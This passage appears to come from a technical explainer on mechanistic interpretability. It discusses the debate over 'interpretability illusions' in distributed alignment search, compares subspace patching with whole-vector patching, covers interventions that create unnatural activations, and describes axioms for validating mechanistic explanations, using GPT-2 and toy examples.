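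Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model choose the wrong one. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference in logits. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that switched to the wrong name.

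| Patched part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only its component that later steps read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only its component that they ignore | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole vector | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP, the trained direction loses most of its effect without the component that the next step ignores, and patching the whole vector slightly helps the right answer. This is the pattern of the two-coordinate example. An MLP has plenty of room for it: this one has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to 768 dimensions, so the next matrix ignores at least 2,304. In the residual stream, removing the ignored component makes little difference. ("Later steps" there means the three heads that do most of the name copying, since no direction is ignored by everything downstream.)

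Training 100 directions at once gave a similar contrast. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, and got an even stronger effect. Whether such a direction exists therefore depends more on the MLP's position in the model than on what the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern in factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored component or patched the whole MLP.

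### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all five researchers who introduced DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such effects occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real representation will often extend into directions that the next layer ignores, because inputs vary there too, and that relying on such a component is therefore not a sign of error.

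Their strongest example uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into the vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues say the third coordinate genuinely carries $x$ and treat the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ as illusory. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along either direction gives an output of 5.

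Wu and colleagues apply the test from the table to the genuine direction, $(0,0,1)$. The component of this direction that the output reads is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this component alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the full change, so the genuine direction fails the test.

That figure depends on leaving the component at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse. Their broader point still holds, though, because the illusory direction does no worse than the genuine one. It keeps 40 per cent of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling, so neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction. The toy network is an extreme case, since its output reads only one direction. GPT-2's MLP passes on 768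 dimensions, which gives the test more information for telling directions apart.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. When they repeated the experiment, patching in the residual stream switched about 70 per cent of answers and patching in the MLP switched 4 per cent, much as before. They interpret the 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can exaggerate an effect. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure on the grounds that several components usually share a task, so one of them can matter without switching the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer, because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and may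 not work for any others.

The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. An MLP with no overall effect might play no part in the task, or it might contain two active parts that cancel. Both sides recognise that, in the toy network, a change of coordinates turns one description into the other. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2, partly because a random MLP gave the same result. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of cancellation as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure.

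### Comparing a part with the whole

Whichever view is right, a researcher can measure how much of an effect the network produces by itself. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each subspace patch with a patch of the whole vector at the same place, since patching the whole vector requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, patching along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the output by 1, patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes it by $-1$, and patching the whole vector changes it by 0.

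Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. In six language models with up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region. The direction trained with DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector in 16,489 of them. In 4,300, the trained direction had a significant positive effect but the whole vector did not, even when they also patched another region. Most of those effects were small.

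Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training directions to match the whole vector's effect instead. Untrained directions, which they computed by subtracting one class's average vector from another's, also had effects close to the whole vector's.

Having a larger effect than the whole vector doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In the residual stream of GPT-2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had an effect of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole vector. The comparison shows only that the extra 17 points are not evidence about what the network normally does.

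### Why a plane fixed in advance is less exposed

The delimiters' value vectors fix the direction $v_1 - v_2$ in advance, so nobody chooses it for its effect on the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments in a similar way, since they used subspaces chosen because they were nearly independent of one another.

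For delimiters, the geometry gives a stronger reason. If the hypothesis is exactly true, two outputs differ by $(a_j - a_i)(v_1 - v_2)$, which lies entirely along the patched direction. Swapping the coordinate is then the same as replacing the whole output, so it cannot have a larger effect.

With a small leak this is still nearly true. In the earlier example with a 0.05 leak, the difference between the outputs $(0.2, 1.8, 0)$ and $(0.95, 0.95, 0.2)$ is 10.6 degrees from $v_1 - v_2$, compared with 45 degrees in the illusion. Swapping the second token's coordinate into the first token gives $(1,1,0)$, close to the second token's full output.

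This protection depends on the hypothesis being tested. Suppose the tokens attend to content, the head's outputs on two inputs are $(0,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$, and later layers read only the second coordinate. The head then contributes nothing to the difference in the model's output between the two inputs. But patching from the second input into the first along $v_1 - v_2$ gives $(1,-1,0)$, which changes the coordinate that later layers read. The swap appears to work although the claim is false. Patching the whole output or comparing the coordinates with the attention weights would reveal the mistake, so both checks should come before the swap.

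Intervening on the whole plane instead of the line can also mislead. Under the hypothesis, outputs stay on the segment between $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the direction in the plane perpendicular to that segment may be dormant. For example, the point $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ is in the plane, but no split of attention between the delimiters can produce it, so the model's response to it would not be evidence about the mechanism.

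### Vectors that no input produces

Moving a point along the segment can cause a related problem, even when the direction is right. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention often create vectors unlike any the network normally produces. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

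Their small example has three ReLU neurons whose sum is positive for class $A$ and zero for class $B$. The third is inactive on every natural vector. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-$B$ vector makes the sum positive, but only by activating the third neuron. Replacing the patched vector with the nearest mixture of natural class-$A$ vectors deactivates that neuron, and the sum returns to zero.

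That nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two class-$A$ vectors, yet the network doesn't assign it to class $A$. An intervention that stays between natural vectors can therefore still produce an unnatural response. In the bracket-counting model, only four splits occur if the attention scores are equal. The count at a split of 0.63, between the second and third regions, may be weak evidence of how the model works, and a split above 1 is impossible.

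Swaps are safer because they use splits that real inputs produce. They are safest in the counting model, where all 1-tokens enter the layer with the same vector, so the swapped residual stream is one that another 1-token could have. In other models, the swap may give a token a split it never has. Grant and colleagues also show that a patched vector can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so it is worth repeating each swap in several sequences.

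### Checking every step of an explanation

An intervention can give the predicted answer even if the explanation gets an intermediate step wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore propose checking internal states as well as answers. They treat an explanation as a program with one step for each part of the network. The researcher must also supply translations from the network's vectors to the program's symbols and back. Four axioms then require the program and the network to agree on nearly all inputs:

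| | Internal states | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| All steps so far | The program, run from the start, reaches the same symbols as the translated vectors | Replacing the first part of the network with the program leaves the answer unchanged |
| One step | The program's step gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own translated state | Replacing only that part leaves the answer unchanged |

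The first row is necessary because small errors in separate steps can build up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", with up to five variables among them. The formula is true only if every clause is true. The network was right 99.76 per cent of the time.

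In their explanation, the first layer gathers the two terms of each clause at the position of the second term. In the next layer, 34 MLP neurons respond to formulas that particular combinations of true and false satisfy. If any of these neurons is active, the network outputs that the formula can be true. This brute-force search is feasible because five variables have only 32 combinations.

The first step matched the network on every test formula, if we ignore the order of terms within a clause. Replacing the first layer with the program changed about 4 per cent of answers. For the neurons, Palumbo and colleagues tried simple rules, which list combinations that activate each neuron, and decision trees, which also allow some combinations to suppress it. The error rates below are the upper ends of 95 per cent confidence intervals.

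| Check | Decision trees | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts the wrong neuron states | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Answer changes when the program replaces everything up to the neurons | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The simple rules look better than the decision trees if we judge only by the answers, but they describe the neurons much less accurately. The low error rates in the second row also depend on the translation back into vectors, which sets active neurons to 2, although a neuron counts as active above 0.5. Without this amplification, the error rates were 24.9 per cent for the decision trees and 13.5 per cent for the simple rules.

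For continuous quantities, the result can depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues checked an existing explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. When they rounded values to one decimal place, the explanation's second step failed completely. It matched perfectly when they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps.

The split between two delimiters is continuous too, so the same choice arises. In the bracket-counting model, the translation could assign each 1-token's output to the nearest of the four predicted points, which should match the token's actual region. The researcher could then replace all the 1-tokens' outputs at once with the points computed from their regions. If the explanation is right, the network should still output the same four counts.
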